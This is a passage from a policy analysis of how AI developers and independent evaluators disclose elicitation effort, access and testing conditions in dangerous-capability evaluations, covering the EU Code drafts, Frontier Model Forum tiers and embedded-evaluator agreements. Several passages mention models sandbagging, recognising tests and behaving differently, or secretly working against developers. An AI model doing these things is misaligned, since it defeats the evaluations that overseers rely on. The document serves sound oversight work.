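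The AI Office is also the only reader that can compare several developers' unredacted descriptions of their elicitation, provided it has the staff. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under these obligations. They warn that the legal threshold, which is based on training compute, may soon cover hundreds of models, and they back a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

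### The target for engineering hours that disappeared

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, went much further on elicitation effort. It asked signatories to put roughly as much work into elicitation for the most severe risks as into their leading non-safety research projects. It proposed two performance indicators, each measuring engineering hours spent on elicitation as a percentage of those spent on the developer's largest internal non-safety project. The targets were 75 percent for evaluations in the highest risk tiers and 33 percent for those in lower tiers.

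If Birch's largest non-safety project took 40,000 engineering hours, its targets would be 30,000 hours for the highest tiers and 13,200 for the lower ones. If Alder's largest project took 2,000 hours, its targets would be 1,500 and 660. Both companies could report 75 percent even though Birch had done twenty times as much work, so readers could not have used the percentage to compare how much work each had done. The percentage was better suited to showing whether a company took safety testing as seriously as its own products. The draft also left unclear whether the hours for each evaluation counted separately or together.

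Microsoft objected to committing developers to a set percentage of engineering hours. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* argues that this would lock in current methods and reduce the incentive to develop better techniques and automated tools. The paper also opposes a duty to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, arguing that this goes well beyond "still-evolving norms". A second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asks the drafters to remove prescriptive qualifications for internal teams, such as a PhD, because no verifiable standard yet links them to good evaluations. It adds that in large companies research teams may devise a test while security engineers run it, so no single profile fits. Neither paper names its author, but *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften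 für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent papers to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

The drafters gave way on some points and held firm on others.

| Objection | Final text |
|---|---|
| A set percentage of engineering hours | No percentage and no hours |
| Prescriptive credentials for internal teams | Still lists a PhD, but as one of several indicative qualifications |
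| Required time, support and compute for outside evaluators | Still requires them, in "adequate" amounts |
| Mandatory outside assessment | Still mandatory, unless the model is similarly safe or the developer has searched and found no qualified evaluator |

The third draft, which the Commission's AI Office issued on 11 March 2025, dropped the hours targets along with every other performance indicator (LexisNexis, 2025). Microsoft's objection may have played a part, but the drafters also had feedback from many other groups. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that a trade association representing Microsoft and other software makers welcomed the final text's added flexibility when it came out.

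Microsoft was probably right about the percentage, since an hours target would penalise a company that automated its search for better prompts. But that objection is much weaker against a rule that only requires developers to report their effort. A company that automated its search could report 300 hours and 4,000 configurations. The drafters could have dropped the target and still required developers to report the figure, but the final Code includes neither requirement.

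### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the developers that the Code covers, has focused instead on what is safe to publish. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) advises testers to consult subject experts throughout an evaluation, but doesn't suggest reporting who they were. It accepts that publishing details helps others reproduce and judge a result, but warns that it can also help people do harm, help a dishonest developer game the test, or leak test questions into the training data of later models. It adds that the law may protect some of the information. As a compromise, it suggests publishing some of the prompts or data and hiding the rest.

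In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum turned this into a scheme for biological evaluations, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts information into three levels of disclosure.

| Tier | Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed analysis, model enhancements |
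| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

"Model enhancements" is the Forum's term for elicitation techniques such as scaffolding and fine-tuning, so the details of elicitation belong in Tier 2. According to a footnote, many experts wanted these details in the public tier, but there was not enough consensus. In the same footnote, the Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might publish estimates of the level of effort, "e.g., number of hours spent", along with general principles such as the use of tools. Few proposals for reporting elicitation are this explicit about publishing hours.

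The scheme isn't entirely consistent, because its summary table puts even "high-level" enhancements in Tier 2, while the footnote would allow high-level principles in public. Like STREAM, the Forum also treats study participants and the engineers who elicited the model differently. It recommends publishing the participants' biological expertise and AI experience, because readers need these to judge the result, but it has no entry for the engineers' expertise.

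STREAM also encourages developers to disclose details of fine-tuning data by counting them towards full credit, while the Forum puts the specific data that made a model better at a biology benchmark in Tier 3, which is not shared even with trusted networks. A developer could perhaps satisfy both by describing the type and amount of data in general terms.

The Forum reports that some experts also want disclosure to depend on the result. They want more openness whenever a developer makes an "inability" claim, meaning that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check it. This suggestion, which is not part of the tier table, would have developers disclose details alongside the low scores they use to justify a release. If a model has crossed a threshold, developers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private.

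### How much elicitation the Forum thinks is enough

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from April 2025, recommends that testers do as much elicitation as the relevant adversaries realistically would, given their resources and alternatives. The EU Code similarly requires developers to match likely misusers, but it also requires them to use state-of-the-art techniques. A developer that worried only about novices could therefore defend a modest effort more easily under the Forum's approach than under the Code.

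The Forum also allows less elicitation when a new model is only slightly better than the last one, since testers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain from elicitation. That approach would have failed on CORE-Bench Hard, where switching to Claude Code lowered Opus 4.1's score and raised Opus 4.5's.

Users often find better techniques soon after a release, so the Forum suggests adding a buffer to the result or giving it an expiry date. An expiry date seems a useful field for a report, because a low score from March that the developer promises to retest in September is a narrower claim than a score with no expiry date.

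The technical report gives shorter times than the EU Code. For models near a threshold, assessments of whether a model has a specific skill needed to cause severe harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings call for more investigation. The two figures may cover different work. The Forum counts from when testers receive the version of the model they are to test, while the Code's 20 days include designing the evaluation, which a team could do earlier on a previous version. A developer that reports "three weeks of testing" should therefore state what work those weeks included.

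In the technical report, the items expected in a write-up include how testers chose their thresholds and why a score does or doesn't indicate a dangerous ability, but not hours or staff numbers. The report also notes that testers analyse limitations such as under-elicitation, and it describes its contents as a snapshot of a changing field.

### Attestation

A developer that can't publish the details of its elicitation can show them to an independent party, which can then provide an attestation, a statement that it has seen them. STREAM gives credit for sensitive details attested in this way.

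The value of this arrangement depends on what the independent party checks. STREAM's main elicitation criterion does not cover hours worked or rejected configurations, so a reviewer could confirm everything it does cover without seeing either. If Alder's engineer worked for only a week, a reviewer could still truthfully confirm that the withheld prompt and scaffold matched Alder's description, and the public would not learn how little work had been done.

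Two statements about the same hacking test show the difference:

- "An independent expert reviewed our elicitation methods and found our description accurate."
- "A reviewer from a government institute spent four days with our logs of sixty configurations and the transcripts of all 60 failed tasks, and knows of no quick way to raise the score."

The second is much more useful to a reader because it gives the type of reviewer, the material reviewed and the time spent, and it answers the question in METR's protocol about whether another team could rapidly improve the result. The reviewer's time matters for much the same reason as the testers' time, because a reviewer who spent only an hour on the logs might also know of no quick way to raise the score.

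The EU Code offers a possible test of independence, under which an outside party is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. A reviewer paid a single fee might pass this test, but a consultancy that earned most of its income from Birch presumably would not.

The AI Office would be well placed to provide attestations because it already receives the unredacted Model Report. But the Code doesn't require it to tell the public whether a developer's elicitation was adequate, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers send. The closest thing to an attestation in Appendix 3 is given to the developer, which may rely on assurance from the outside evaluators it hires that they have enough staff.

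### What a total gives away

Developers have three main reasons for withholding information about elicitation: it could help attackers, it could help competitors, and it takes work to produce. All three are serious when the information is a jailbreak or a scaffold's code, but much weaker when it is a total, such as "500 hours by two specialists over six weeks".

The risk of publishing an effort total depends on the score reported with it. If Birch reports that specialists spent 500 hours and the model still failed 60 tasks, an attacker learns only that the job is hard. If one engineer raised a biology score from 20 to 80 percent in an afternoon, the total would show attackers how little effort the ability takes to obtain, and there would be a case for keeping it in the Forum's second tier. Readers most need the totals that accompany low scores, and those are also the safest to publish.

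A competitor would learn roughly how many people Birch assigned to testing, but not what they did. The second draft's percentages would have revealed more if a company had published them with its hours. From 6,000 hours and a figure of 75 percent, a competitor could work out that the company's largest non-safety project took 8,000 hours. The Forum's scheme lets trusted competitors see Tier 2 material, which suggests that its members worried more about misuse than about trade secrets when they put elicitation details there.

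Burden is the weakest of the three reasons if a rough estimate is enough, as it is in the Forum's footnote. Deciding which hours to count is harder. The Forum advises testers to work closely with the teams that train and refine the model after its main training run, and the Code requires them to match the scaffolds that products will use. If Alder's engineer borrows a scaffold that the product team spent a year building, "one afternoon" accurately describes the engineer's time but leaves out that year of work. Birch could make the opposite mistake and count a whole year of product work as elicitation for a single hacking test. Microsoft warned in its response to the second draft that readers could misinterpret figures for computing power because developers have no standard way of tracking them. Developers have no standard way of tracking hours either, so one that publishes a total should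 also state whose time it includes and what the team inherited.

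## Access: the conditions under which outside evaluators test

The total hours spent on testing are informative only if the testers could use them effectively. A developer's own staff usually can, because they have the model, its logs and the colleagues who trained it. Outside evaluators have only what the developer chooses to give them, and the "access" field of a report covers the terms on which the developer gives it.

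Suppose Alder and Birch each invite an outside evaluator to run the test of 100 hacking tasks. The evaluators are equally skilled, and each spends 320 person-hours. Alder's evaluator sends eight people for five business days, and Birch's sends two people for 20 business days.

| Item | Alder's evaluator | Birch's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A checkpoint (a version saved during training) from a month before release | The version that Birch will release |
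| Safeguards | On | One version with them, one without |
| Interface | Text in, text out | Also fine-tuning and the probability of each token |
| Model's reasoning | Hidden | Visible in full |
| Time | 5 business days | 20 business days |
| Rate limit | 30 million tokens a day | 180 million tokens a day |
| Information | A product description | Birch's own test results and scaffold |

If the model uses 0.9 million tokens per task, one run of the test takes 90 million. Alder's evaluator can use 150 million tokens in its five days, enough for one full run and two-thirds of another, so it can't compare even two configurations on all the tasks. Birch's evaluator can use 3.6 billion, enough for forty full runs. Alder's eight people would spend much of their 320 hours waiting, or working on a handful of tasks and assuming the others would give similar results.

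The conditions in the other rows take up hours too. Alder's evaluator has to look for jailbreaks before it can measure anything the model refuses to do. Hidden reasoning makes it harder to tell why a model failed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, can help evaluators tell a refusal or deliberately weak effort (sandbagging) from a real limit. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading chains of thought. Alder's evaluator also has to build a scaffold in the same week that it runs the test, while Birch's starts with one that already works.

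### Three levels of access

Until recently, evaluators and developers had no shared vocabulary for these differences. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose one that separates model access, information and time, then combines them into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts, read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
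| AL2 | Grey-box: also some view of the model's internals, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of the internals, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

With black-box access (AL1), evaluators can look for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release. They can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which elicitation techniques they try. Knowing the elicitation effort therefore matters most to readers at this access level.

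Grey-box access lets evaluators make some measurements with far fewer requests. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 3 percent of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers has a 54 percent chance (0.97²⁰) of never seeing the correct one in twenty samples. If the question is multiple choice and the interface reports token probabilities, the evaluator can get the 3 percent figure from a single request. Fine-tuning on custom data also gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do, because it can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

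At AL3, evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal states while it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that testing only inputs and outputs had missed. This access also carries the greatest risk of theft, since someone who sees enough of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by keeping the model on the developer's servers or having evaluators work on site.

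The information an evaluator receives about the developer's own testing matters most for elicitation. At the minimal level, the developer only makes assertions about its internal runs and elicitation techniques, perhaps as yes-or-no answers. At the substantial level, it describes its methods and sample sizes, and at the comprehensive level, it shares full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR a minimal version by confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a confirmation would reveal a large gap between the two teams' scores, but it wouldn't help METR find out why its own score was low.

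Charnock and colleagues compare the 20 business days in the EU Code with the time evaluators actually get. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can use basic prompting and existing benchmarks but usually lack time to build a scaffold or rerun failed tests. Longer periods cause delay, and the developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the version tested may differ from the one released. STREAM's criterion on model versions is meant to catch this difference.

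The levels describe access but do not require anyone to disclose it. The EU Code requires "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe that these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and they expect the match to shift as practice improves. A developer could easily print "AL1, five business days" in its model report, but that would not be enough to compare two evaluations. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary queries, visible reasoning and a version of the model without refusal training all as black-box methods, so an evaluator with only ordinary queries and one with all three both have black-box access. They also assume that staffing stays the same however long the evaluation lasts, so that more days mean more expert hours. That assumption does not hold for Alder's and Birch's evaluators, so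 a report should give days and staff separately.

### Testing with and without safeguards

The safeguards row matters because refusals can change what a score means. If Alder's model solves 40 of the 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails the other 40, it scores 40 percent. Without the refusals, it would score between 40 and 60 percent. Alder's 50 percent threshold falls in the middle of that range, and no amount of prompt tuning on the other 80 tasks would show whether the model is above or below it.

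In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues make the general case for reporting tests of a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past its defences. Testing with them shows how well those defences work, though only against attacks the testers thought to try. The paper also explains what each combination of results implies.

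| | The version with safeguards reliably refuses | The version with safeguards often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even as a model that anyone can download | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | May be safe behind a controlled interface, if the developer guards against theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

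Under-elicitation puts a model in the top row when it belongs in the bottom one. This mistake is especially serious in the left-hand column, because a developer might then let anyone download a dangerous model, which can't be recalled afterwards. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do, so even placing a model in the top left cell is a judgement about probability.

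In a survey of company reports, few covered model versions both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 gave scores for both. Google reported only the version with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but didn't define the term, so readers could not tell how often that version still refused. Meta described some tests as running "without guardrails", but the models tested still refused requests. Outside evaluators mostly tested the version with safeguards, possibly because developers gave them nothing else.

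These examples suggest that "safeguards off" is too vague unless the report also gives the share of tasks that the model still refused. Bowen and colleagues define a version without safeguards as one that complies with every request it is able to fulfil, and they point out that a developer may not already have one. Many developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they would have to make a version without safeguards separately. For details too sensitive to publish, the paper proposes mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies.

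### What outside evaluators report about their own limits

Outside evaluators have been more open than developers about their testing conditions, partly because the evaluators don't set those conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents that companies use in-house. METR gives the assessment window as 16 February to 16 March 2026. It states that each company supplied its most capable internal models at the time, with their raw reasoning, and redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

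A reader learns from those three statements that the model versions were the strongest available and that METR could read their reasoning. The window contains 21 weekdays, about what the EU Code suggests for a single evaluation, but it covers four companies. The dates alone don't show how many people were involved or how they divided their time, so a reader can tell little about the effort behind any one finding.

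AISI, a government institute, attached caveats about the scaffold and the number of attempts to its study of token limits on hacking tasks. Its test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of limited time. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's model report, say that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-government evaluator, had less than a week of access. Charnock and colleagues' account of short time frames implies that a low score from that test would show little more than that the model had no obvious dangerous ability.

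IAPS makes the complaint more general, arguing that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's CAISI all lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that the problem is getting worse because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Their outputs are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, especially about deception.

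METR's later reports concern what evaluators may publish. METR lists the non-public evidence it used for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report. The evidence included five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where such evidence affected a conclusion.

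Six months later, METR had deeper access but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their work. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That table is a useful model for reports on elicitation. An evaluator that can't describe a scaffold can still disclose that the scaffold exists, that the evaluator's conclusion depends on it, and that the developer asked to keep the details private.

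### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

Publishing terms of this kind is voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to standardise them with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They object that it doesn't specify when each method of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator could sincerely disagree about whether Alder's five days were sufficient, and readers would need the figures to judge for themselves.

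Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that its donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

His point about future access is the most relevant to elicitation. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid unwelcome results, and AEF-1 can't remove that reason. Without changing any scores, Birch's evaluator could stop at configuration 30 instead of 60, and the report would look normal. Publishing the hours would reveal this only if readers had a similar evaluation to compare them with. A log of what the evaluator tried would reveal it more reliably.

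The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, is more specific about disclosure. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed it. They want evaluators to be open about how they tested, what they found, what access they had and "the broader terms of the evaluation". Developers could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The signatories also want funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report, which partly answers Bak-Coleman. The letter lists access as something to disclose, but not days, staff or computing power, although "the broader terms" could be read generously to include them all. It cites AEF-1 as one example of how to codify such conditions and notes early adoption by the AI evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

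### Evaluators inside the companies

The letter responded to a change in how outside testing works. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the appeal. Outside tests used to come shortly before release and cover only the final version. But a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk often depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught several recent incidents that arose earlier in development.

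Embedding would also remove most of the handicaps in Alder's column. The evaluator would see the real scaffold, the internal results and the model's reasoning, and would have months to use them. Embedding would not settle whether readers could tell how much effort went into the testing, and the arrangements made so far handle this differently.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) addresses the risk that models secretly work against their developers. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on the result. Apollo Research warns that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if they get too little access or too few resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Readers would therefore want a report to state how much access and what resources the evaluators had.

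Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it can't make all its safety information public, so it will let evaluators see the information and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The evidence in METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, which shows how much Anthropic can remove. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had required redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

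OpenAI thinks the most useful reports state the claim that an evaluation was designed to test and share the available evidence that the result is valid. It separates claims about what a model can plausibly do from claims about how robust its safeguards are and from comparisons between models under equivalent conditions. This helps with elicitation, because a team that wants to compare two models fairly may hold the scaffold fixed, while a team looking for the limit of one model should change it freely. But a report could state its claim and describe its checks without mentioning how many days the evaluators had.

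On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives figures that most evaluation reports lack. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will spend about 4,100 hours, nearly thirteen times the 320 hours that each of the invented evaluators had. Apollo Research considers the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work essential to the deal.

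Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in more detail. Apollo Research will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. So if an OpenAI engineer mentioned that the team had spent only one day eliciting a capability, readers might never see that figure, though they could learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited the conclusions.

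Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and carry out elicitation experiments. Concentrating effort on one run may reveal more than spreading it over ten, but a report would have to state the narrow scope plainly for readers to know which models the findings cover.

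GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month as the Forum's letter, treats duration, timing and disclosure as separate design questions. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Regular reports would make elicitation effort easier to judge, because readers could see whether a finding still held after three more months of testing.

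The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, adds pressure but little detail. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's November agreements fulfil that pledge, even though they fall short of Altman's pledge. Readers can't learn from the Accord pledge alone how long the auditors worked, how many there were or what they could see, and a company could keep it with an auditor working under Alder's terms.

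### Whether access counts as evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, September 2026) challenges much of this enthusiasm. Published soon after the companies' promises, it discusses how to make the results useful. Its distinction between access and evidence is sound. If a report states that six evaluators had employee-like access for four months, the reader knows they had the opportunity to find a problem, but they might have spent the time on something else or lacked the skill to recognise what they saw.

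In its November assessment, METR had high access but still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about how to put the evidence together. Outsiders couldn't see the redacted material, so they had to rely on METR's judgement about it.

Supporters of embedding have partial replies. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, concedes much of the point in remarks that EconoTimes attributes to TechCrunch, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Apollo Research's method of testing explicit claims requires the evaluator to conclude whether a claim held up or explain why it could not tell, which ties access to a finding.

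When judging elicitation, access matters most if the model scored low. If an evaluator with poor access gets a model to break into a network, the transcript is evidence that the model can do it, so the access hardly matters. But Alder's evaluator, with five days and 150 million tokens, could have missed almost any capability.

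## What developers have disclosed in practice

Most readers never see a developer's logs, so they depend on its model report. Reed and colleagues graded three such reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (22 May 2025), and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June 2025). STREAM didn't exist until August, so none of the companies could have written with it in mind.

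The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues considered only companies that had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or one with too little information about these tests to grade. The results therefore describe something close to the industry's best practice in spring 2025, and the average was probably worse.

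Reed and colleagues had time for only one grader, instead of the usual two, to make the first pass through the Gemini report. They sent their grades and reasons to each company's safety team before finalising them. This step matters for grading elicitation because a company would know if the graders had overlooked a paragraph about its prompts.

### Sixteen of 23 criteria

Of STREAM's 28 criteria, 23 apply to a model-graded test with a human baseline, and Reed and colleagues also use 23 as their total. For 16 of these, at least one test in the reports earned half a point or more, and for eight of the 16, at least one test earned the full point.

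These totals combine the best answers from all three companies, and results from single tests were generally much worse. The table shows two tests from OpenAI's report and the best result from each of the other two companies.

| Model | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
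| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (biology research tasks) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting, and a proxy test for weapons knowledge | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The companies also left out different information. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google published confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores but no confidence intervals. Secrecy is unlikely to explain either omission, since another company published that kind of information about the same test.

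The o3 report shows how the choice of test format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI ran the virology test in a format where only one answer to each question is correct, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, which is harder. In that format o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at troubleshooting than o1. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report. But OpenAI didn't explain that scores in the easier format might have reached their limit.

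### No credit for elicitation

No test in the three reports earned even half a point on the other seven of the 23 criteria. These include example test questions, "falsification" conditions (results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk), and 3.iii, which covers how testers elicited the model's abilities.

The minimum for 3.iii has five elements, and a report that lacks any one of them normally scores zero, so the reports that scored zero may still have included some information about elicitation. A developer could print its prompt, name its tools and scaffold, explain its sampling, and still get the same zero as one that described none of these things, because it didn't mention whether it had fine-tuned the model.

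Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many model reports give some basic information about elicitation, but they complain that readers can't use it to judge whether a score comes close to what the model can do. In its o3 report, OpenAI concedes that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". A lower bound is not very useful alone, because a model with a lower bound of 40 percent might be capable of scoring 45 percent or 90 percent.

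They suggest the companies may not have thought the details important, or may have withheld them because they could help attackers or competitors. Secrecy is a plausible reason for leaving out jailbreaks or fine-tuning data, but a poor one for leaving out the number of attempts, because all three have published attempt counts for at least some of their tests.

Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test new models under significant time constraints, citing a 2025 Financial Times article about OpenAI cutting the time it spent on safety tests. At least some of what the public knew about testing time in 2025 therefore came from a newspaper.

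#### Thirty-three private questions

One of the tests in the Claude 4 report had 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues use this test to argue for publishing an example question, since outsiders couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a project. With so few questions, it is also important to know which ones the testers used for tuning.

The international network of government institutes recommends putting 20 to 30 percent of items in the evaluation set. If Anthropic had followed that split, it would have had 7 to 10 of its 33 questions left for the final score. At a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error on 8 questions is about 18 percentage points, which makes the score too imprecise to be of much use. Scoring all 33 questions cuts the standard error to about 9 points, but any tuning on the same questions would inflate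 the result.

Testers with a small private test must accept one of the two problems unless they can tune on similar questions from elsewhere. If a report identifies the tuning questions, readers can tell which problem they face.

### Eight companies and the EU clause

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' public reports with the elicitation clause in the EU Code. Its entry is "Not Mentioned" for five companies: Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max).

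The gap is most worrying for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, because anyone can download them and their developers can't recall them, though Llama 4 and R1 came out months before the Code did. The entry could mean that a company elicited its model carefully without describing the work, ran one quick test, or published no dangerous capability tests, in which case it had no elicitation to describe.

The other three companies reported a lot. The table groups the institute's findings by type of information. "Weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

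| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Tools and scaffolds for weapons and hacking tests; prompts revised after reading failures | Tools for hacking tests; custom training, scaffolds and prompting on unspecified tests | Scaffolds for hacking, AI research and deception tests; tools for hacking; prompting for weapons and hacking |
| Resource ceilings | Flexible token limits for hacking | No entry | Runs of 45 minutes and 2 hours for AI research |
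| Attempts | 5 on long virology tasks | 12 on hacking tasks | 10 to 50 for hacking, 50 for deception tests |
| Version without safeguards | Used for weapons tests | Used on unspecified tests | No entry |

Google's limits for AI research are the most precise in the table, and another developer could copy the test design exactly. The testers gave the model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of 2 hours. Both total about 32 hours, so the testers were apparently dividing one fixed budget in two ways to see which worked better.

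The attempt counts are also precise, but differences between them make scores harder to compare than they look. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on one attempt in ten, and testers count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 10 attempts, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 percent. With OpenAI's 12 it is 72 percent, and with 50 it is over 99 percent. If Google scored its hacking tests this way, the same model could fail the task often or almost never, depending on where in Google's range of 10 to 50 attempts the test fell.

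OpenAI's methods are the hardest to interpret because the company named several techniques without saying which tests it used them on. A reader who sees a low GPT-5 score can't tell whether the testers used custom training for that test or only typed in the questions.

The institute looked for the techniques that the Code gives as examples of elicitation, such as scaffolding and prompt engineering. Its comparison doesn't cover hours spent, staff expertise, rejected configurations or separate tuning sets. An entry shows that a company used a technique at least once. A long entry may mean that the team did more elicitation or that it described its work in more detail.

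Both studies cover Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues gave it no credit for describing elicitation, while the Future of Life Institute listed scaffolds, budgets and attempt counts in its entry. The institute counted any mention of a technique, whereas STREAM gives no credit for an incomplete description. The studies also covered different tests. Reed and colleagues graded only biology, while nearly all the detail that the institute found concerns hacking, AI research and deception. For weapons tests, the institute lists only the style of prompting. Google seems to have described its elicitation much less fully in biology than in those other areas.

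### Anthropic's reports in autumn 2026

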